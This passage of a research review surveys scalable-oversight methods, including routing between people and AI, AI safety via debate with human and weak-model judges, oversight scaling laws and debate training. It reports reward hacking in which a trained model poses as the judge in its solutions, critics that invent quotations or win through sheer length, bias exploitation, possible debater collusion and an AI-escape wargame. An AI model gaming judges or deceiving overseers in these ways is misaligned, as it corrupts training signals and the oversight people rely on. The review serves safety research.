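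Accuracy on factual search probably fell sharply because the assistant had no web access. Unaided raters may have looked up the answers, and seeing candidates may have discouraged raters from doing so. Overall accuracy fell with candidates only because of this set. Across the other seven, candidates raised accuracy by a little over one point.

However, missing web access cannot explain all the lost corrections. With candidates, raters made about 220 fewer corrections of Sonnet's errors than they did unaided. Unaided raters made only about 165 such corrections on factual search and cultural knowledge, the two sets where the benchmarked models could search, so even if all of those were lost, more than 50 losses came from other tasks. The same argument does not work for subtasks, because unaided raters corrected about 200 of Gemini's errors on the cultural questions alone, nearly as many as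 were lost in total with subtasks.

The answer key is doubtful on two tasks. Neither people nor models spotted deceptive messages better than chance, which suggests that they shared a different idea of deception from the one behind the answer key. On the preferred-reply task, raters did not see the earlier conversation that the original user saw. In one case, the user had preferred a reply that mentioned a film. Sonnet criticised the mention as out of place, and all three raters given its candidates agreed, but nobody could tell from the excerpt whether the film had come up before.

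### Whether the help caused the losses

Shi and colleagues collected the unaided and assisted judgements in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. The differences may therefore come partly from who took part. Only 11 people provided the 1,920 unaided judgements of robot plans, about 175 each, and only 13 provided the unaided judgements on bias and fairness. A few unusually good or bad raters could change either result.

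The team also found two faults in its data that had distorted the comparison. On factual search, older judgements had raised the number of unaided raters to about seven per question, compared with three assisted raters, and larger groups tend to vote more accurately. On the cultural questions, the software had discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of their format but almost none of the answers given with subtasks, which had created most of the apparent benefit of subtasks. The team fixed both faults before calculating the published results.

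Experiments with tighter controls support the view that suggestions draw people towards a model's answers. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labelled texts on subjective questions. Suggestions from a language model made them more confident but no faster, and moved their labels towards the model's. The model scored much higher when graded against these labels than against labels from people who had worked alone. A developer who tests a model against AI-assisted labels could therefore greatly overestimate its performance.

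The form of help still seems to matter. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance*, Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 450 people to report illegal social media posts with no AI, with one suggested law and a reason for it, or with arguments for and against several laws. When the AI was wrong, people who saw arguments for and against chose the right law more often than those who saw one suggestion, though each person judged only two illegal posts. Sonnet also offered several candidate answers, but gave only a reason in favour of each. Arguments against each candidate might have made its weak points easier to see.

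### The ceiling under perfect routing

Routing avoids some of these problems because it can use people's unaided answers. With perfect routing, accuracy would be the AI's own plus the share of items where only the person is right. For Sonnet and unaided raters, that is 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. In the study by Xu and colleagues, perfect routing would have reached almost the same accuracy, 77.8%.

Assistance lowers this ceiling because it makes raters' errors more like the AI's. With raters who had seen candidates, a perfect router would reach only 72.4%. For Gemini, the ceiling falls from 76.6% with unaided raters to 71.4% with raters given subtasks.

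Shi and colleagues also compared pairing a model with people to pairing it with a second model. On the test items, a perfect router, which always picks the partner that is right if either is, could reach 78.1% to 79.1% accuracy by combining either model with people, but only 74.9% by combining the two models. They conclude that people add more to a model than another model does, even though people were slightly less accurate.

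The ceiling overstates what people know, however, because it also counts their lucky guesses. On a question with two options, a coin flip would be right on half of the AI's errors. If every question were like that, as about half in the study were, a perfect router could combine Sonnet with a coin flip and reach about 83%, more than it could with the raters. No real router can tell a lucky guess from an unlucky one, so part of the gap between 65.3% and 78.0% can't be closed.

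### Why real routing gained so little

The best real router in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* fell far short of the ceiling. It raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%, a change too small for the study to distinguish from chance. Raters were right and the AI wrong on 85 questions, but the router sent only nine of those to raters. Choosing the cut-off afterwards to fit the answers would have raised accuracy to only 69.5%.

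Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, model, type of help and confidence measure. For each, they used the routing rule that did best on the test items, which overstates how well routing works. Even so, routing averaged 0.3 points below the better of the person and the AI. Some combinations did help. Routing between Sonnet and unaided raters reached 68.0% across all the test items, compared with 67.0% for Sonnet alone, but perfect routing would have added 12 points.

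A router needs to find questions that the AI gets wrong and people get right. Confidence is a poor way to find them, partly because low confidence often marks questions that are hard for everyone, as the averages from Xu and colleagues show.

| Who was right | Share of questions | AI's average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 41.0% | 0.81 |
| Only the AI | 27.9% | 0.77 |
| Only the raters | 8.9% | 0.65 |
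| Neither | 22.2% | 0.52 |

The AI was least confident on questions that both it and people got wrong. A low confidence cut-off therefore sends people many questions that they also get wrong, while a higher one starts to replace the AI's correct answers. In the fact-checking experiment, routing worked because people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low.

Confidence is also only a moderate guide to whether the AI is right. In tests by Shi and colleagues, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one about 73% of the time for Sonnet and 68% for Gemini, where chance would give 50%. Rescaling the scores to match average accuracy does not solve the problem, because it hardly changes how the answers rank.

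On the deception sets that Xu and colleagues used, confidence was no better than chance at indicating which answers were right. GPT-5-mini was right on only 59% of the agent logs, yet its confidence stayed high. Similarly, on 39 unsafe robot plans that people had correctly refused, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer all five times, so the router, which compared the consistency of the people's answers with that of Sonnet's, kept Sonnet's answer.

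A router could instead use the content of a question. Xu and colleagues noticed that people were good at spotting social manipulation, such as a chatbot steering a conversation towards someone's email address, while the AI was better with technical threats such as suspicious links. Shi and colleagues turned patterns like these into instructions for a language model, which read each question and chose whether a person or the AI should answer it. This router scored about one point lower on average than the AI alone, a difference that could be due to chance. On robot plans, deceptive messages and sabotage, this router and the one based on consistency both missed the same 59% of the corrections that people could have supplied. On the other five tasks, they missed only 3 to 4%.

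## Non-experts judging debates between AI systems

Routing relies on clues such as the AI's confidence to find its errors. Debate instead gives a second AI an incentive to find those errors and explain them to the evaluator, who is called the judge.

### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems through debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two systems receive the same question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a person decides which one gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing flaws in the other's case. Developers would reward the winner during training. If this taught the systems to answer truthfully, they could later answer questions without a debate.

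In one of the paper's examples, a person asks where to go on holiday. One system says Alaska and the other says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an express passport service takes only two weeks. The judge may not have known any of this but can follow each step. The first system would lose if it now switched to Hawaii, because it would have given up on Alaska. The debate therefore stays on one line of argument, and the judge doesn't have to hear everything about both places.

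Debate could let a judge settle questions that are too big to check directly. Suppose one system gives a count of the prime numbers up to 2²⁰ (about a million). The judge cannot test every number, so the system must also give a count for each half of the range. If the total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them must be wrong, and the opposing system identifies which. The first system then splits that half in the same way. After 20 splits, a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

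Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. A judge with limited computing time can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking one system's answer. With two perfect debaters, the same judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, a class thought to be much larger, which includes perfect play in many board games.

Irving and colleagues describe this as an analogy, since people are not algorithms and real debaters are not perfect. For people, the proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say only experiments can show whether the claim is true in a given setting.

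One reason for doubt is that the prime-counting debate works only if the opponent knows which half is wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater hides a false step so well that the opponent can't locate it for the judge. The same review mentions an earlier suggestion that debate helps only judges who are already fairly capable. A judge who can't tell a refutation from an empty reply gains little from hearing the debate.

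### Short debates about a story

The first experiments used human writers in place of AI debaters. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) took questions from QuALITY, the set of long stories that Bowman and colleagues also used. For each question, one writer argued for the right answer and another for a tempting wrong one, and both picked supporting passages. The judges were 194 online workers, who had only 90 seconds to consult the story.

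Judges who saw the chosen passages were more accurate than those who saw only the story. Adding the arguments did not improve accuracy further. Google DeepMind's fact-checkers later also did better when given quotations, but not when given a one-turn debate.

The writers in that experiment had not replied to each other, which is arguably the point of a debate. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, therefore added a counter-argument to each side and gave 16 selected judges five minutes per judgement. Judges who saw only the story and the passages were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. When they also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. They declined to answer in the remaining cases. These differences could be due to chance,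 and the rise in wrong answers disappeared when the researchers increased the penalty for errors.

In both experiments, the judges could look things up in the story themselves and could not question the debaters, which limited how much debate could help. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) lists these conditions, along with shorter debates, among the likely reasons that the results were worse than in a later experiment.

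### Hiding the story from the judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes that later experiment, which used the same stories but did not let judges read them. Researchers call this information asymmetry, because the debaters can see evidence that the judge cannot. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debating team. Debaters could show the judge short extracts, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew they were genuine. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

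The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge talks to a single adviser. They assigned the adviser to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and the judge did not know which. This imitates a model that has learned to win approval whether or not it is right. They repeated both set-ups with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and advisers.

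| | Debate | Consultancy | Consultancy, adviser arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debaters and advisers | 84% | 74% | 60% |
| GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | 87% |

The judges began with almost no idea of the answer, so all of these results are well above where they started. With human debaters, debate beat consultancy (p = 0.04), even though the debaters revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Debate had no advantage when GPT-4 made the arguments. GPT-4 argued so badly for wrong answers that judges rejected those arguments more often than they accepted its arguments for right answers, so adding an opponent helped little.

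Michael and colleagues also looked at why judges went wrong. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after debate, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, a problem that better debaters might fix. In a third of the mistaken verdicts after debate, the judge had stopped too soon.

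The experiment was small, with 19 participants, six of them members of the research team. People served as both debaters and judges, and the consultancies began months after the debates. The comparison between debate and consultancy is therefore less reliable than a randomised one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit from AI debaters. GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. The debaters could quote the story the questions were about, and software marked the quotations that matched it word for word. The human judges, whom the researchers had selected and trained, were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the two answers.

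Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to accuracy. However, the judges' confidence was a useful guide to which verdicts to trust. They were at least 75% sure of their verdicts on 65% of the questions, and 94% of those verdicts were right. An organisation could send the remaining questions to someone else.

### What the hidden text contributes

Information asymmetry makes it easier for any kind of help to show a gain, because people who cannot see the story are close to guessing and almost any genuine evidence will improve their answers. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debate raised accuracy by 28 points over people with no help. Consultancy raised it by 18 points even though the adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so the opponent in debate accounts for the other ten.

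The hidden text also gives the honest debater decisive evidence, because the judge can trust a verified quotation from either side. Khan and colleagues say that without verification, a dishonest debater could invent a different story and the judge could not tell. Irving and colleagues similarly say that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin shows heads or tails if nobody reveals it.

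These judges could also have answered the questions themselves if they had read the story, so they lacked information rather than understanding. An evaluator facing a much stronger AI may have all the evidence and still be unable to follow it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that when weak model judges could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not help them significantly more than simply asking them the question.

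A group at New York University tried to test debate with human judges who understood less than the AI systems advising them. In two small pilots, five people who could not program decided which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. Each pilot had only ten debates and ten consultancies, in which a single AI adviser replaced the two debaters. On easy problems, GPT-4 Turbo could not argue competently for the wrong output. On harder ones, Claude 3 Opus made too many mistakes on both sides, and it refused to help when its instructions hinted at lying. The judges did well even with a single adviser, so there was little deception for debate to expose.

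The group dropped the project in that form and did not count it as evidence against debate. That seems right, but the pilots also provide no evidence for debate when the judge lacks the skill to do the task. Today's models argue far better than the models in the pilots did, so the main obstacle may be gone.

### Contested claims about COVID-19

People often already have an opinion on a question, though rarely when it concerns the plot of an obscure science-fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 68 judges, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges decided whether specific claims were true, before and after three rounds in which GPT-4o acted as either two debaters or a single consultant and could cite reference sources.

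| Judges' prior views | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped mainstream and sceptical judges equally, by about seven points. The benefit looks much larger for mainstream judges in the abstract because the figures there are debate's lead over consultancy, which was 15.2% for mainstream judges and 4.7% for sceptical ones. The lead was larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them worse. The lead for sceptical judges could be due to chance.

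The paper also reports how many sessions had a consultant arguing for the truth and how many for a falsehood, so a correction rate can be calculated. When the consultant argued for the truth, judges' accuracy rose from 62% to 84%. When it argued for a falsehood, their accuracy fell from 61% to 37%. Mainstream judges were easier to mislead than sceptical judges. Their accuracy fell from 64% to 29%, while that of sceptical judges fell from 58% to 47%. Judges who were sceptical about COVID-19 may have been more reluctant to believe any adviser, though the experiment did not test that.

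Mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies, where the AI had no opponent. Debate also led them to correct about 43% of their initially wrong answers.

The two groups began with nearly the same accuracy, so their general outlook had little effect on how they judged detailed claims, such as how cloth masks compare with surgical ones. The experiment therefore provides weaker evidence about correcting strongly held false beliefs than its design suggests. The published version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two subjects.

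### Unfamiliar science and a wrong starting belief

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) is the largest and most recent of these projects. Its experiments involved 507 people and a much stronger debater, Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion. The debates used no hidden text.

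The researchers first asked judges about a general belief, such as whether anyone has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. They balanced the groups so that roughly half the judges held the wrong belief at the start. Judges then chose between two specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or that it only funded exploratory research and then lost interest. They chose again after reading a debate with three short turns per side.

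| | Judges | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, all | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, right general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, wrong general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| Consultancy, all | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate led 19 people to switch from a wrong answer to the right one and four to switch from right to wrong, a significant improvement (p = 0.028). In consultancy, slightly more people switched to a wrong answer than to the right one, yet participants' confidence rose from 57% to 73%, a larger increase than in debate.

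But 57.6% accuracy is far from reliable when there are only two answers. 53 of the 92 judges were right, and guessing would have produced about 46, so the difference could be chance. Judges with the wrong general belief were right less than half the time, even after the debate. Of those who had started with the wrong specific answer, about a third changed it.

The improvement may also look better than it is because accuracy started at 41.3%, so a debate that merely confused judges into guessing would raise it towards 50%. Guessing cannot be the whole explanation, because judges with the right belief also improved, although neither their change nor that of judges with the wrong belief was significant by itself.

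In the same research, judges in two more groups read debates and gave a verdict alone before discussing it. Adding them to the earlier 92 gives 324 judges, whose accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This larger sample is stronger evidence that debate helps and that it beats guessing, but the gain is ten points rather than sixteen.

Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carries over to related questions. To test this, they had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers note that people asked about the same question they had just seen debated had almost the same result. But the uncertainty on that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the comparison does not establish that any benefit carried over.

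The answer key may also contain errors. The researchers wrote the statements themselves from reliable sources, and no specialist checked them. One of the general beliefs they count as true is that 3D printing has "enabled the artificial fabrication of human organs", which a well-informed judge could reasonably dispute. If a few labels are wrong, a good debate could lower the measured accuracy.

### Group verdicts

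If one judge is right 58% of the time, several judges voting might do better. When three judges decide independently and each is right with probability *p*, the chance that the majority is right is

3*p*² − 2*p*³

At *p* = 0.6 this gives 65%, so voting adds about five percentage points. When *p* is below 0.5, voting lowers accuracy because it reinforces shared mistakes.

To estimate the effect of combining judges' votes, Carro and colleagues sorted 216 judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The judges never voted together; the researchers combined their answers afterwards. With simple majority voting, the groups' accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. With weighted voting, which gives more weight to confident judges, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Both gains are significant, but after the debate, weighting the votes added only two correct verdicts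 out of 72.

The result depended heavily on what the group's members believed at the start. With weighted voting, groups ended at 86.1% when most members began with the right general belief and at 44.4% when most began with the wrong one. An organisation would not know which kind of group it had, and hiring more raters will not remove a misconception that is common among them.

Discussing the debate didn't clearly improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, 127 people discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%. In another, 105 people each discussed it with two AI models, one assigned to each side, and their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance. Having people vote separately, without discussion, seems to be cheaper and at least as accurate.

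A group's confidence could also help decide which verdicts to trust, but an individual judge's confidence was of limited help. Only 28% of judges said they were at least 85% sure after a debate, and 75% of those judges were right. Khan and colleagues' judges were much more reliable when confident, perhaps because they had verified quotations to rely on.

### Debate against the three bars

Debate usually improves non-experts' judgments when it lasts several rounds. The gain is largest when the debaters can quote a text that the judge has not seen. It is smaller on contested claims and unfamiliar science, where judges have to weigh arguments against their own beliefs.

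Meeting the added-value bar is much harder. Most of these experiments measure success against consultancy, not against accepting the AI's own answer.

| | Consultancy | Debate | AI asked directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, hidden stories | 78% | 88% | 92.5%, with the story |
| Carro and colleagues, unfamiliar science | 48.8% | 57.6% | 85 to 93%, five other models |

A model that could read the stories did better by itself than people judging a debate, though the two figures do not come from exactly the same questions. On the science questions, five commercial models answered far more accurately than the human judges did after a debate. Even weighted voting, at 65.3%, was well below the models' accuracy. Carro and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater because it does better than those models on general benchmarks, but they do not give a score for it on these questions.

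Consultancy is such a low bar because the researchers force the adviser to be wrong half the time. The results on COVID-19 claims give an idea of how different open consultancy, the comparison that Recchia and colleagues recommend, could look. Judges there were right 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If an AI chose the right side on 90% of claims and judges responded to it in the same way, open consultancy would give

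0.9 × 84% + 0.1 × 37% = 79%

Judges were 70.1% accurate with debate. At these rates, both open consultancy and accepting the AI's answer outright would be more accurate than debate once the AI was right on more than about 70% of claims.

A supporter of debate can reply that this comparison assumes an honest AI. Debate is meant for systems that might not say what they know, and if a model lies when asked directly, accepting its answers could be much less accurate than these figures suggest. With the hidden stories, debate would beat acceptance if fewer than 88% of the AI's direct answers were right, which is not far below its actual score. On the science questions, that threshold falls to 58%, so debate would be useful only against a system that was deceptive or incompetent on a large scale.

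The experiments also made the judge's task easier by ensuring that one of the two answers was right. On questions that an AI really gets wrong, both debaters may defend wrong answers, or the debater with the right answer may not understand why it is right. None of these studies held debates only on questions that the model had got wrong, which would measure the correction rate that matters most.

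Evidence on whether debate will keep helping judges as debaters improve is thin and mixed. When Michael and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with skilled human debaters, accuracy rose from 78% to 84% in debate and fell from 80% to 74% in consultancy. Neither change was statistically clear, but the pattern is consistent with better debaters exposing more lies than they get away with. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found, in a study of 369 people, that the style of argument shifted verdicts by 8.6 points, whichever side was right. A system rewarded for winning could learn to exploit such weaknesses.

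Using human debaters may also have made winning dishonestly look harder than it is. Michael and colleagues warn that their dishonest debaters may have missed winning strategies or given up too easily. An AI system that practised against judges over many thousands of debates would have much more time to find such strategies.

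## What happens when the judged model is much stronger

The human studies cannot show what happens when an AI is much more capable than the people judging it. Most questions hard enough to challenge such an AI have no answer key, and having people read thousands of long arguments is slow and expensive. Researchers therefore often use a weaker language model as the judge instead of a person.

### Weaker models as stand-ins for people

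In these experiments, a small or older model is the judge, and a larger one writes the arguments. Researchers set the capability gap by choosing the models, and they use questions with known answers so they can check the judge's verdicts.

The main doubt is whether weak models judge as people would. Carro and colleagues found that human judges improved after reading debates but weaker models mostly did not, so a debate that fails to help a model might still help a person. Success with model judges may also not carry over to people, because the judge and the debaters often come from the same model family. The judge may follow the debaters' reasoning more easily than a person could, or share their blind spots.

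The findings also matter because model judges may become the actual evaluators in training, rather than stand-ins for people. In the blog post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect developers to use current models as judges when they train the next generation, since one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, too many for a person to read in time. People would design the rules of the debate and audit the results.

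*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic, science and reading, with Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as debater and four models as judges. Debate beat consultancy throughout, though this was an easier test than the comparison with the judge answering alone.

When the debaters could see a text that the judge could not, debate helped every judge except the weakest. Giving the judge the text helped more. On text questions where nothing was hidden, the results depended on the judge:

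| Judge | Debate compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No clear difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Worse |

The weakest judge probably couldn't use the arguments, and the strongest had no stronger model to learn from. The results for the two judges in between are the most relevant to oversight, and they suggest a small benefit at most.

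The same study also let the consultant, or one of the debaters, argue for the answer it had chosen. In open consultancy, where the consultant had no opponent, judges believed it about equally often whether its choice was right or wrong. With an opponent present, judges rejected far more of the wrong choices but also more of the right ones. Because the model had usually chosen correctly, overall accuracy with an opponent was no higher than in open consultancy, and sometimes lower.

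### When a critic helps a weaker judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate works if the judge can see everything. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. A second copy, the critic, decides whether it agrees and explains why. After further exchanges, a weaker model judges whether the solution is right. They compared debate with open consultancy, which has no critic.

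The problems came from programming competitions and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. If 60% of solutions were right, a judge that approved everything would be 60% accurate but score only 37.5 out of 100.

| Problems | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Gain from debate, in points |
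|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the judge's instructions |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | 14.0 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Claude Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | 15.7 |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings, by 7 to 16 points, and made no clear difference in the other two. In the three where it helped, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected hardly any more of the right ones. But in most of the experiments with people, assistance mainly made them accept more of the AI's right answers.

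Elasky and colleagues explain the split by two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and better at checking solutions than at producing them. All five pairings met the second condition. In the two that gained nothing, the critic classified solutions about as well as the judge did when it saw only the solution.

The judge also has to check the critic's objection instead of repeating it. The researchers reviewed samples of correct verdicts to see whether the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairings, judges with a critic did so at least 90% of the time. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67 to 82% of cases without a critic but only 16 to 31% with one. It seems to have stopped checking once it had the critic's opinion, as did many of the people in earlier sections.

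A single critique worked almost as well as a full debate. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement reached the same verdict as judges of the full debate 94 to 99% of the time. Their scores were within three points of the critic's own. Judges already knew the critic's view from the opening statement and had something to check, so further argument seldom changed their minds.

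The judge's score is close to the critic's. If the judge does no better than the critic, a developer could drop the judge and use the critic's verdict. The judge would be worth having only if it caught a critic that was mistaken or lying, but these critics were not assigned a side to defend.

A follow-up post by the same team, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), reports that in the larger Qwen pairing, the judge's recall (the share of cases it identified correctly) was 87.5% when the critic was right but 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop occurs because critics go wrong on harder problems. Even so, the team concludes that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping", which weakens the team's claim that the gains come from the judge's checking.

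The follow-up adds three pairings on mathematics. Debate gained over consultancy in two of them, bringing the total to five of eight. But the gpt-oss judge scored 74.6 with debate, 68.2 with consultancy and 75.0 when it saw only the solution. Debate beat consultancy there because the proposer's extra arguments in consultancy had misled the judge. Debate beat showing the judge only the solution by about five points or more in four of the eight pairings.

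A reader of the post objected that macro-F1 can favour debate because it rewards judges for giving a balanced mix of verdicts. Elasky and colleagues recalculated the results with a measure on which random guessing always scores zero, and all five gains remained significant. The gains in plain accuracy were smaller, from 2.5 to 10.9 percentage points.

Five or eight pairings can only suggest a rule. In each of the original five, either both conditions held or neither did, so the results can't show which one matters. The pairings that gained also used the most capable models. The two largest gains came where the judge was furthest behind the debater, which is encouraging, but both were on the grid puzzles, so the kind of problem may explain them.

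### Estimating success at larger gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to measure how quickly oversight fails as the gap grows. They had models of many strengths play four games, each with an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it. Each model received a rating in each role on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. An overseer with rating *G* beats an opponent with rating *H* with probability

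1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the judged model wins half the time. It wins 24% of the time when rated 200 points lower and 9% of the time when rated 400 points lower.

These ratings measure skill at the game. The researchers measured general ability with scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. A model with a 400-point lead would win about ten votes out of eleven. They then fitted lines showing how skill at each game rises with general ability, and used them to estimate the overseer's chance of success against an AI 400 points stronger.

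| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly the killer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden malicious change in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

At this gap, a judge would get about 52 of 100 debates right, two more than by guessing. At larger gaps, the estimate falls towards 50%. Elasky and colleagues cite debate's figure as the highest of the four, but guessing gives the right answer in half of debates, whereas random play almost never wins the other games.

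The estimates already allow for help from models of intermediate strength. In what Engels and colleagues call nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees the next. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If three steps each had an independent 80% chance of success, all three would succeed only about 51% of the time.

In one hopeful result for debate, on a set of questions designed to catch common misconceptions, more capable judges did better, while stronger debaters were no better at defeating the judge. Engels and colleagues partly expected this, because a stronger debater also faces a stronger opponent. The pattern did not hold on every set of questions. The estimates also assume that the two debaters oppose each other, but two advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge.

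### Training against a weaker judge

Models rewarded by human approval can become more convincing without becoming more correct. Training against a model judge carries the same risk, and Irving and colleagues proposed debate partly as a remedy. Experiments that only prompt already trained models to debate therefore leave out much of the proposal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an early training experiment, found that judges became four percentage points more accurate after the debaters had trained to win. Training consultants to persuade the judge brought no such improvement.

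Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the smaller and weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. They used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model judge supplies the reward. In the ordinary set-up, the model wrote a solution, the judge gave eight separate verdicts, and the reward was the share of favourable verdicts. In the debate set-up, the same model also played a critic, which received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. A third set-up, for comparison, rewarded answers that matched the answer key.

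| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with the answer key:

(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 0.45

The two-point gain is modest, but the critic's effect after the peak matters more. With the judge alone, the model's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, whereas with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its best. This matters because a developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

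The model trained without a critic had fooled the judge by posing as the judge or as a critic in its solutions. Almost a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such passages. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. The debate-trained model did not develop this trick, though it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

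However, the critic learned to manipulate the judge too. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques until it won almost every time, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which may also have stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the reward favoured objections, and late in training the critic rarely confirmed any.

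Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to under 50 words. The critic then began to invent quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply to the critique kept the judge reliable for longer and led to more accurate solutions, although it had made no difference with the normal judge. This suggests that Elasky and colleagues' finding that replies added nothing may not hold for much weaker judges.

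Another test examined how well the critic could persuade the judge of the truth. The critic learned to classify solutions fairly well when the researchers trained it with the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Knowing the right answer was evidently easier than convincing a weaker judge of it, and the same problem might arise when a person judges a far stronger AI.

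In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, debate training also made solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with baseless objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the problems were too easy for the model at the start. Still, both experiments show that solutions can improve while the critic behaves badly.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept a critic that sometimes lies, because developers would discard it after training and keep only the solver. They compare it to a defence lawyer, who makes the strongest case whether or not the client is guilty. This works if pressure from the critic makes the solver more accurate, but it does little to help a person who has to decide whether a particular critique is true.

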